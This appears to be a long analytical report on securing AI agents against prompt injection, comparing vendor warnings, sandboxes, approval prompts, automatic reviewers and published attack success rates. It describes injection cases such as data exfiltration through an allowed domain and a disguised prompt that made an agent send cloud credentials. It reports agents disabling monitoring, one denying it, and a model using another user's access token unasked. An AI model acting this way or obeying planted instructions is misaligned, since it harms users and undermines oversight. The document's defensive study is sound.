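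Microsoft's guidance is also hard to reconcile with its new "Guardian Agents", which investigate when a score changes and can contain the suspect agent on their own. If models can't be trusted, a Guardian Agent needs watching too. Riley notes that people keep control of the policies and approval rules, which limits the damage a bad Guardian Agent could do. It could still miss an attack or shut down a healthy agent.

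Recent incidents support keeping the limits outside the model. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions because the instructions set the task's limits but the network did not enforce them. According to guidance from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a misconfigured sandbox was the main cause of seven of eight documented containment incidents. Zorz, who reports both findings, adds that two OpenAI coding agents disabled alerts or removed a monitoring connection during 2026, and that one of them denied it. Eight incidents are too few to give a reliable proportion, and they include only those that somebody noticed and wrote up, but they suggest that an external limit helps only if it is configured correctly.

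Anthropic's system cards report tests of prompt injection and tests of how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes the model as sometimes too eager in coding and computer tasks. In one case it lacked the credentials for a job, found an access token that belonged to another user, and used it without asking. An injection filter would not have caught this, because there was no injected prompt. The cards describe the model, so a buyer still has to work out what such behaviour would mean in a particular product with its own permissions.

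For each risk on its map, Google states whether "model creators", who train models, "model consumers", who build products with them, or both can reduce it. It lists both groups for leaks of sensitive data but only model consumers for rogue actions. That makes sense for permissions and approval prompts, which are part of the product. It is harder to defend for accidental rogue actions, which Google says people sometimes call misalignment, because a company that uses another company's model can restrict it but has little power to retrain it.

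### What risk remains, and who accepts it

OpenAI admits that certain network features carry risks that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". This is candid, but OpenAI attributes the shortcoming to the industry and does not say how large it is. Labelled settings typically come with an explanation of what changes, what risks may follow and when the access is appropriate.

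The help page, unlike the February announcement, includes a term under which OpenAI offers labelled features on an "optional and early access basis", outside the representations and warranties it makes for its generally available services. OpenAI tells users to switch these features on only if they understand and are comfortable with the additional risks. The label therefore warns customers about risk and also transfers part of it to them.

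OpenAI will remove a label once it decides that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. It sets no threshold for that decision, such as a maximum attack success rate, so outsiders can't tell how close a feature is to losing its label or check afterwards whether the removal was justified.

Microsoft asks for acceptance when the Windows agent feature is turned on. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can enable it, which does so for every user of the computer. A parent who has read the warning can therefore make agents available to a child who hasn't, and the child will receive the later consent prompts about folders.

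Nadella says explicitly that a model provider's assurances don't relieve a business that deploys the model of responsibility. *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026), an unsigned Business Index newsletter, concludes that buyers now bear the cost and the liability. The point about cost is fair, since somebody has to pay for the monitoring, but liability depends on contracts and law, which Nadella's essay can't change.

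*Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) presents the October controls as features of Microsoft 365 E7 and of Project Perception, the company's security system. Microsoft sells both the agents and the controls meant to secure them, so it has a reason to stress the danger and at least as strong a reason to play it down. The more serious limitation is that these controls suit organisations with security staff, whereas the owner of a home PC has nobody to read a risk score.

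Anthropic and OpenClaw leave much of the remaining risk with users. In its 2025 documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic made users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. OpenClaw users take on more risk because no company monitors their installations. They choose the model, the tools and the exposure to the internet, and the maintainers warned in their security documentation in early 2026 that no setup was perfectly secure.

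### The case for releasing anyway

Developers give several reasons for releasing agents whose weaknesses they acknowledge. OpenAI argues that some users may be comfortable with the risk and should be able to decide for themselves, particularly when their own private data is at stake. This argument is strongest when the person who decides is also the person who would be harmed. It is weaker for an agent that reads email, because a mailbox is full of other people's messages. A friend who emailed the user about an illness, for example, had no say in how the agent was set up.

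Some developers also argue that gradual release makes products safer. Microsoft says the limited Windows preview lets it gather feedback and strengthen security before wider release. According to the page, users of earlier builds could keep agents out of the six folders only by turning the whole feature off, while later preview builds ask for consent and allow a different setting for each agent. Anthropic made a similar argument when it opened its Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, saying that internal tests could not reproduce the full variety of real browsing.

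Developers can learn from use only if they notice failures. Crashes are easy to notice, but it is much harder to spot a hijacked agent sending an ordinary-looking email from the right account. A preview with few users may also attract few attackers, who have more to gain once the product is popular. Few reported problems during a preview are therefore weak evidence that a wider release would be safe.

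In its December 2025 post on hardening Atlas, OpenAI likened prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and considered a complete solution unlikely. People still use email despite phishing, and filters, warnings and quick responses keep the losses tolerable. OpenAI expects to manage prompt injection in a similar way, by finding attacks early and making them harder to carry out.

The comparison with phishing is reasonable as a forecast, but it misses two differences. A phishing email has to deceive a person, who may become suspicious, while an injected instruction acts on the agent and the user may never see it. And because people differ, an email that fools one employee may fail on the next, whereas an attack that works on one mail agent has a good chance of working on every other agent with the same model and settings. Nadella's comparison with insiders also misses this second difference,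 since human insiders differ from one another too.

### The case against relying on warnings

Critics object that a warning leaves a technical judgement to a user who can't make it. OpenAI announced its warning labels together with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that cuts many of ChatGPT's outside connections. When Lockdown Mode reached personal accounts in June 2026, Willison (2026) welcomed it because its restrictions don't depend on a model's judgement. He also concluded that if ChatGPT needs this mode, its default settings don't robustly protect data against a determined attacker.

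OpenAI said in February that the mode was unnecessary for most users and meant for people such as executives and security teams. Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, repeated in June that it wasn't for everyone and recommended it to people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle. These statements are compatible with Willison's, because OpenAI is judging how likely an attack is and he is describing what would happen if one came. The advice to ordinary users is sound if attackers pick their victims one at a time but much weaker if they send the same email to a million people, and users have no figures to determine which is happening.

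In January 2026, Willison criticized Anthropic's safety advice for Cowork, its desktop agent for people who don't program. The advice told users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection, which he thought was unfair to expect of people without a technical background. The mail agent's owner would face the same difficulty. Knowing that any email might contain hidden instructions doesn't help the owner decide which emails to keep from the agent, and a fraudulent reply may look like the forty legitimate replies around it.

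Developers can fairly answer that the warnings supplement other protections. OpenAI lists sandboxing, monitoring and checks on outgoing web addresses among its defences, and these operate whether or not anyone reads a warning. Microsoft leaves its feature off by default, which also protects users who never open the settings page. The critics' case is therefore stronger when the risk comes with the product's main function than when a risky feature stays off until someone turns it on. The mail agent's owner, for instance, can't refuse mail from strangers and keep a useful product.

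### Publishing the threat model

Kohnfelder and Shostack propose publishing the full threat model, which could never fit on a label of a few words, for the "customer" who evaluates a product or builds it into a larger system. They doubt that it would help the public. Medical devices already come with long lists of everything that has ever gone wrong, and adding security warnings might only make those lists worse. They also note that the easy advice to end users for many security problems is "don't enable that."

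They argue that the question of whether a product is secure has no useful answer until the buyer and seller agree on what "secure" means. A published threat model shows which threats the designers anticipated and what they did about each. A customer can compare these with the threats it cares about and discuss the differences. Without the document, the customer has to reconstruct the analysis, which takes a lot of work even when the source code is public, because some decisions and operating procedures aren't in the code.

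A published threat model is most useful when one product is connected to another. If a developer states that a component doesn't check its inputs, the company using it knows to add a check. Otherwise, each may assume that the other is responsible. Agents often have many such connections. For example, a business that connects the mail agent to its payroll system needs to know whether the agent's developer expected it to handle only correspondence.

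Kohnfelder and Shostack want published threat models to include threats that the developer has already dealt with, since a reader who sees no mention of a threat can't tell whether the designers solved it or never thought of it. They also want the defences described, because otherwise nobody can judge whether they are adequate. Their examples of good practice include SecureDrop, a system through which whistleblowers send documents to journalists, and the Covid exposure notifications that Apple and Google designed. Many objections to the notifications concerned designs that critics had imagined, and a public list of risks and mitigations gave the debate a factual basis. Their position paper doesn't measure the benefits of disclosure, since it relies on examples they chose rather than a survey.

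Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that publishing a threat model doesn't show attackers how to break a product, because it describes how the developer has secured it. If publication would help an attacker, there is probably a real vulnerability, and the developer should fix it instead of hiding it. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to. Iran presumably worked hard to conceal the details of its Natanz nuclear facility, and the Stuxnet malware still reached it. A developer can withhold details that need protection and still disclose that a defence exists, just as banknote printers keep some anti-forgery features secret but acknowledge having them.

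They concede that almost any documentation helps attackers slightly. They also concede that they have met one real dilemma, which arises when a product already has users and must stay compatible with a weak older design. Even then, they favour telling customers, who can decide how urgently to upgrade.

Publishing most of an agent's threat model would give attackers little help, even though developers cannot fully fix prompt injection before publishing and customers have no safer version to upgrade to. Attackers already know that emails can carry instructions, and they can buy an account and experiment. Firm restrictions, such as Lockdown Mode's limit on browsing to cached pages, work whether or not attackers know about them. However, a list of the phrases missed by a filter for suspicious wording would be directly useful to attackers. A developer could publish the restrictions and the accepted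 risks in full while keeping the filter's known failures private until it has dealt with them.

Showing the document to customers under a confidentiality agreement would avoid even that problem. Kohnfelder and Shostack think this is better than nothing, but it loses the benefit of wide review and comes too late for a buyer who is still comparing products. OpenClaw's policy has many exclusions, but anyone can read it before installing the software. Readers learn that the maintainers won't treat an injected instruction as a flaw in itself, and can decide not to connect the agent to their mailbox.

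## User controls and how people use them

The most reliable control a user has is to deny an agent access to the mailbox, but then the agent can't handle their mail. Developers therefore offer controls that let people use the product while limiting what can go wrong. Some work regardless of what the model outputs or whether the user is paying attention. For example, a hijacked agent can't reach a network address that its sandbox blocks. Other controls depend on someone's judgement at the right moment. An approval prompt always pauses the agent, but it stops an attack only if the user notices something wrong and clicks "deny".

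### What each control does for the mail agent

Few products offer all of the controls below. The last column shows what each one relies on once someone has set it up.

| Control | Effect on the mail agent | What it leaves open | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by default | No agent reads the mailbox until someone turns the feature on | Everything after that | The system |
| Separate agent account | The computer can limit and record the agent's actions separately from the owner's | Misuse of anything the account can reach | The system |
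| Scoped access | The agent can read mail and write drafts but not send them | Misuse of the remaining access | The system |
| Site permissions | The agent opens only listed websites | Leaks through a listed site | The system |
| Sandbox | Programs the agent runs can't reach private files or unlisted servers | Messages sent through a mail tool outside the sandbox | The system |
| Administrator policy | An employer blocks mail to outside addresses | Harmful mail to colleagues | The system |
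| Approval prompt | The owner sees the recipient and attachments before a message goes out | Approval without reading | The user |
| Watched session | The owner can stop the agent partway through | Anything the owner misses or notices too late | The user |
| Automatic review | A second model blocks messages that don't fit the request | Vague requests and misjudged actions | A model |
| Log | The owner can find out later what the agent sent | The damage already done | Whoever reads it |

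Even the enforced controls depend on someone choosing sensible limits. Cowork, for example, can access only the folders its user selects. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists three ways to share a folder: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. The right choice depends on the task, and a user in a hurry may pick the broadest access.

Restricting an agent to approved sites may not stop it from sending data to an attacker. In Codex, OpenAI lets developers list the domains the agent may contact and the kinds of web request it may make. But a permitted site may accept data from anyone, as an outsider's report about Cowork showed. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's Anthropic API key. Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic because Cowork can't function without it, so the agent uploaded the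 user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry any key except the one it issued for the session. It also concluded that allowing a domain means allowing every function available there.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explained in October 2025 that a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. A hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read if the network is left open, and it could escape the sandbox and regain network access if files are left unprotected. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, the product's file tools and its connectors to other services run outside the sandbox. The sandbox therefore would not stop a mail connector from sending out a private message.

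Some products instead check the text of a command before running it, which is weaker protection. The security company Adversa AI found ways around such filters in 10 of 11 open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

Enforced limits matter most when users unknowingly give the agent an attacker's instructions. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included a step to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. When Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's request has little basis for blocking this, because the user did make the request. A limit on file access or outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack.

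Logs have a similar weakness, since a hijacked agent's actions can look authorised. Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Cowork's virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their machines. Administrators can export event records afterwards, but they can't watch activity live. Few people seem to check such records. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026, in which only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did.

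### The Windows agent workspace

Microsoft combines several of these controls in the Windows agent workspace, described here as of December 2025. The setting that enables it contains no AI itself. It gives each agent its own account and creates a workspace, a second Windows session with its own desktop, where the agent can click and type while the user keeps working. The workspace limits what the agent can see of the user's desktop. Microsoft chose this design because it is lighter than a full virtual machine. The company was still refining the security model at that time.

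In the later preview builds, the user chooses "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent. The choice covers all six folders an agent can request (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos), so a user who always allows an agent access in order to share some photos also gives it access to Documents.

Under "Never allow", agents can still open any folder that all signed-in users can open, such as a public profile. They can also use any app installed for all users, although the owner can install an app for particular people or agents instead. Connectors run inside the workspace by default, and Windows asks for permission before an agent uses one.

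Only an administrator can switch the feature on, but Microsoft's principles state that administrators should have no special access to an agent acting for someone else. The principles also call for tamper-evident logs and for plans that users can review and approve. These are design goals, and some preview builds may not meet them.

For the mail agent, the workspace would offer good protection against the theft of files from the owner's folders. If the owner chose "Never allow", a planted email couldn't make the agent attach a tax return from Documents. The email could still make the agent forward a tax return already in the mailbox, because that requires no access to the owner's folders. None of the settings Microsoft describes limits whom an agent can write to once its owner has connected it to an email account.

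### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode concentrates on how data gets out. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, lists the tools that the setting restricts by rule:

- It switches off agent mode and deep research, which carries out long research tasks on the web.
- It limits browsing to cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.
- It prevents ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis.
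- It prevents users from giving network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing space.
- It restricts images from the web and in ordinary replies, since image addresses can leak data.

Users can still upload files, generate images and share conversations, and ChatGPT's memory works as before. An attacker's instructions can therefore still arrive in an uploaded document or a cached page. These instructions might make ChatGPT give a wrong answer, but the attacker should find it much harder to use them to send the user's data anywhere.

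Connected apps are the largest remaining gap. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. On company-managed accounts, the administrator chooses which apps to allow. OpenAI advises administrators to avoid all untrusted apps. It rates reading from a trusted app as medium risk, because the app can supply data worth stealing. It rates writing through a trusted app as medium risk if only trusted people can see the result, and high risk if the administrator can't be sure of that. By this test, permission to email any address is high risk, since the recipient could be the attacker.

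OpenAI also warns of leaks through unforeseen combinations of features and through undiscovered techniques. Lockdown Mode has no effect on Codex's network access. Users of personal accounts can switch the mode off for a single chat, so the protection depends partly on whether they leave it on when it gets in the way. Company accounts are stricter, because restrictions from a Lockdown Mode role override permissions from an employee's other roles.

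The mail agent can't run in Lockdown Mode on a personal account because agent mode is disabled there. A company could let ChatGPT read mail through an approved app but block it from sending any, which would satisfy Meta's Rule of Two. Employees would get summaries and suggested replies but would have to send each reply themselves.

### How often people approve

Anthropic has published the most data on how people use these controls, nearly all of it from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither post states how many prompts its figure covers or over what period.

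A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97% of all prompts. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Its records show which button a user clicked but not whether the user read or understood the command.

Anthropic's stronger evidence is that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users evidently do object when they have something to judge. But they may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, so the comparison isn't a clean test of attention.

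Many users also turn off the prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more enthusiastic from the start, which could explain some of the increase.

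In the August data, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. For 43% of users, the rule covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. These users still saw prompts for other actions, but they had removed them for some of the most dangerous ones.

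Anthropic suggests that experienced users move from approving Claude's actions to monitoring them. New users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, where a turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and its next stop. The reasons for interrupting make this less reassuring as evidence about security, since none of the five most common concerned an attack. Claude classified the reasons, and the top two were to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) and to stop Claude when it was slow or doing too much (17%). Users who interrupt often are following the work, but they may notice that an agent is slow without noticing that it has been hijacked.

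### What user studies found

Researchers can use surveys to ask about attention, which telemetry can't measure, although respondents may overstate how careful they are. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

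Respondents were more careful about some kinds of access than others. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which rules out the mail agent.

Wu and colleagues asked about seven kinds of agent action, from reading secret files to using the internet. They found that 64% of respondents often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Reviewing code doesn't protect against an action that leaves no trace in the code, such as sending a password to a stranger.

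Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. People who take more risks may also hear about more incidents, so the result doesn't show that warnings make people careless. But it gives little support to the idea that better-informed users will read the prompts.

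Anthropic tested behaviour more directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in an artificial environment and had no files of their own to lose, so people may do better on their own computers. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% fits habituation, the tendency to stop noticing a warning after seeing it repeatedly, though people who click quickly may also see more prompts, which could explain part of the fall. Habituation can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six testers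 approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

The closest study to the mail agent is Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. In August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in software supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan compared three arrangements:

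| Arrangement | Participants | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules covered spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and participants set each one to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. People who had written rules felt no less in control than the others, even though they blocked less.

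Not every unrequested action was harmful. Most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many real travellers would welcome the call. Other approvals are harder to defend. When asked about every action, about a third of participants let the agent read private messages that the task didn't require, and a fifth let it announce publicly that they were travelling. The simulation used no real accounts, so these choices had no real consequences for participants.

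### Automatic review by a second model

If people rarely refuse dangerous commands, a second model might review them better. Claude Code's auto mode uses one. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, but most other actions go to the reviewing model. This model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not web pages, file contents or the agent's explanations, so planted text can't reach it directly and the agent can't justify its actions to it.

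A quick first check passes most actions, and a slower one reviews any that look risky. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise.

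The reviewer's error rate depends heavily on the test. Anthropic first reported that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, or about nine cases, which is too few for a precise estimate. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. In the later experiment with paid testers, the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands, while the testers missed 86%.

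Outside researchers found much higher rates when the user's request was vague. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the reviewer allowed it.

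| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions | Approved during the original tasks | Approved once the request stated the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 54% | 8% |
| Codex | 84 | 93% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% |

Most of these errors came from missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't help Codex or Qwen Code, because nobody had stated the rules it needed to apply. When Yang and colleagues repeated the tasks with the limits written into the requests, none of the agents attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, those limits came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will often forget to state some of theirs.

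An earlier test of Claude Code's reviewer also produced poor results. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a miss rate as high as 81% and reports that 36.8% of actions never reached the reviewer. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) describes a test of the same product, AmPermBench, with 128 prompts and 253 actions that changed something. Yang and colleagues took their vague requests from AmPermBench, so the two sets of results aren't independent. Both sets concern agents that exceed their instructions, and neither shows how often the reviewers miss a planted attack.

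Anthropic found a related problem in its own 52 cases. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't clearly permit an agent to overwrite the work's shared history. The mail agent's owner, who asked it to "answer what you can", said even less about what it may do. Adding "write only to people who have emailed me, and attach nothing" would help a great deal. The mail program could also enforce that limit, without relying on a model to interpret it.

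Anthropic originally wrote that auto mode was "arguably" a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. That is compatible with its later decision to make auto mode the default, which rests on a comparison with how people typically behave. The testers' results support the comparison, although Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

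### Fewer prompts and firmer limits

Sandboxing routine actions cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, though Anthropic gives no sample size. The usual reply to the evidence on habituation is that products ask too often, and that users might pay attention if the only prompts left were the few that deserved it. Anthropic's figure doesn't show that staff read the remaining prompts more carefully.

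Yan's results suggest that showing people fewer prompts isn't enough to make them block more unrequested actions. When a model handled the routine actions, participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18, including all seven for unrequested actions. They blocked no more of those seven than people who saw every prompt. The session took only about 11 minutes, so the study can't rule out a benefit over weeks of use, when fatigue has longer to build up. But participants, like Anthropic's testers, approved many unrequested actions while they were still fresh, which suggests that people have trouble judging the requests as well as getting bored.

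Better prompts may help with that. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of changes were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review. This is a correlation, and careful people may simply do both. Still, the finding is consistent with the high rejection rate for plans, which also give the user something concrete to assess. For the mail agent, a prompt reading "Send to a new address, with your 2025 tax return attached?" would be more useful than "Allow the agent to use email?"

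Enforced limits also reduce the harm from a wrong approval, even if nobody reads more carefully. In Yan's study, people who saw every prompt approved about 40% of the unrequested actions. If an action requested by a planted email had the same chance of approval, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent three emails would succeed at least once 78% of the time. At that rate, approval prompts are useful as one layer of protection but unreliable as the last one.

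The mail agent could therefore read mail, write drafts, and send replies without attachments to people who had already written to its owner, all without asking. It would have no access to files outside the mailbox. It would ask before writing to a new address or attaching anything, and a fixed cap on recipients would apply even if the owner approved the message. A planted email could still get the agent to send an embarrassing reply to a known contact. To prevent that, the owner would have to read every draft, and the agent would save much less time.

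## Attack tests before release and attacks seen afterwards

Whether limits like these are worth the inconvenience depends partly on how often a planted email would fool the agent. Developers estimate this by attacking their own products before release and measuring the attack success rate. Once a product is in use, researchers can search for attacks that other people have planted. The two kinds of evidence are hard to combine because professional testers try as hard as they can, while most people who have planted text on the web so far have made little effort.

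### How a test is built

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test that closely resembles an attack on the mail agent. The user asks an agent to summarise an email in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent follows them and discloses sensitive information. A program generates the malicious emails and rewrites them based on how the agent responds. Google makes these attacks as strong as it can, because it would learn little from weak ones about how exposed the agent is. For its Workspace products, Google also has specialist teams simulate attacks by hand.

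Anyone building an attack test has to choose the user's task, the planted text, the attacker's goal, the number of attempts, whether the attacker can learn from failure, and which safeguards are on. Any of these choices can change the result by more than the difference between two competing models' results.

An agent's task determines which product surface it uses, such as a coding tool or a web browser, and attack success can differ between surfaces. VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting.

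Results also depend on the planted text, which can change while a test keeps its name. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark called Indirect Prompt Injection. In July 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also started requiring that its blocking classifiers, which intercept dangerous requests, stay on during outside tests, so the new attacks may not account for the whole change.

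Some testers write scenarios specifically to make a model fail. On OpenAI's automated attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol followed planted instructions 3.77% of the time. OpenAI also gave the model a browsing task alongside a simulated message board, where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the board's instructions in 52% of runs, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company repeatedly revised this test to provoke such behaviour, so the 52% describes a deliberately hard case.

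The attacker's goal determines what counts as a success. If the goal is to make the mail agent forward tax documents, a tester could count every run in which the agent starts to obey, or only those in which the documents reach the attacker. The second count will be lower, especially if an approval prompt or a cap on recipients can block the email.

Safeguards can considerably reduce the rate of successful attacks. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The safeguards from the product's original preview reduced that only to 7.6%, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. A rate measured with safeguards is closer to what a user of the product would face than a rate for the model alone.

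The results of a test can look mild or alarming depending on whether they are counted by attempt or by scenario. Gray Swan attacked Claude Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Without the extra safeguards against injection, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios, or 78%. The rate per attempt is more useful for estimating how many attacks would get through, and the rate per scenario for estimating how many situations a persistent attacker could eventually exploit.

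### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish

In early 2026, buyers had little basis for comparing how well models resisted attacks. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 gave absolute attack success rates for each surface, with and without safeguards, over one to 200 attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores without separating surfaces or showing the effect of repeated attempts. Google described Gemini 3 as its most secure model yet and reported improvements over earlier models, but no absolute rates by surface.

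OpenAI has since narrowed the gap:

| Document | Absolute attack rates | Separate rates by surface | Rates after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to 200 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 (compared in early 2026) | Benchmark scores | No | No |
| Google, Gemini 3 (compared in early 2026) | Relative improvements only | No | No |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to 200 |
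| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Yes | Combined rate | Yes, up to 15 |

Both September cards use Gray Swan's benchmark, which reuses attacks submitted in public competitions. The scenarios involve stealing data, destroying it, compromising systems and making unauthorised payments. Anthropic reports that, in its version of the test, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded at least once 0.1% of the time after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. OpenAI reports 8.5% after 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

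These figures favour Anthropic, but they aren't a precise ranking. Anthropic's test used 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's used 1,810. Anthropic switched off its injection-specific protections but left its standard classifiers on, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. That difference, if it mattered, should have helped Astra. The low rate for Fable 5.1 is also based on only five successful attacks in about 7,100 runs.

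The breakdown by surface is more useful to the mail agent's developer than the overall rate. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it used a graphical interface, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. An agent that reads mail through a dedicated tool may therefore be safer than one that clicks through a webmail page, even if both use the same model. The developer can't make that comparison from OpenAI's combined rate.

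OpenAI's own test of indirect injection gives a much lower attack success rate for Astra. Only 0.21% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% against Sol. The attacks were generated by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist such attacks, so some of the improvement may be specific to GPT-Red's attacks. The Gray Swan result is better evidence of how Astra handles attacks from other sources, and there too the success rate fell by more than two-thirds.

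Readers can easily attribute the attack success rate in Anthropic's coding results to the wrong model. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier often mistakes these tests for dangerous hacking and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with 40 coding scenarios, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests nominally sent to Fable 5.1. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% attack success rate fairly describes the product as tested, because users get the same substitution, but it is mostly a result for Opus 4.8. With probes that inspect incoming content for injected instructions, the rate fell to 2.05%.

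None of 720 attempts against Anthropic's newest models in Claude Code succeeded in the July test, and no attack succeeded against the browser agent built on Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. Two months later, a different attacker succeeded at least once in 27 of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5 without probes, although Opus 4.8 answered more than half of the requests. The earlier zeros apply only to the attacks tested. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of what users do, a true failure rate of about 2% of scenarios could still produce no failures.

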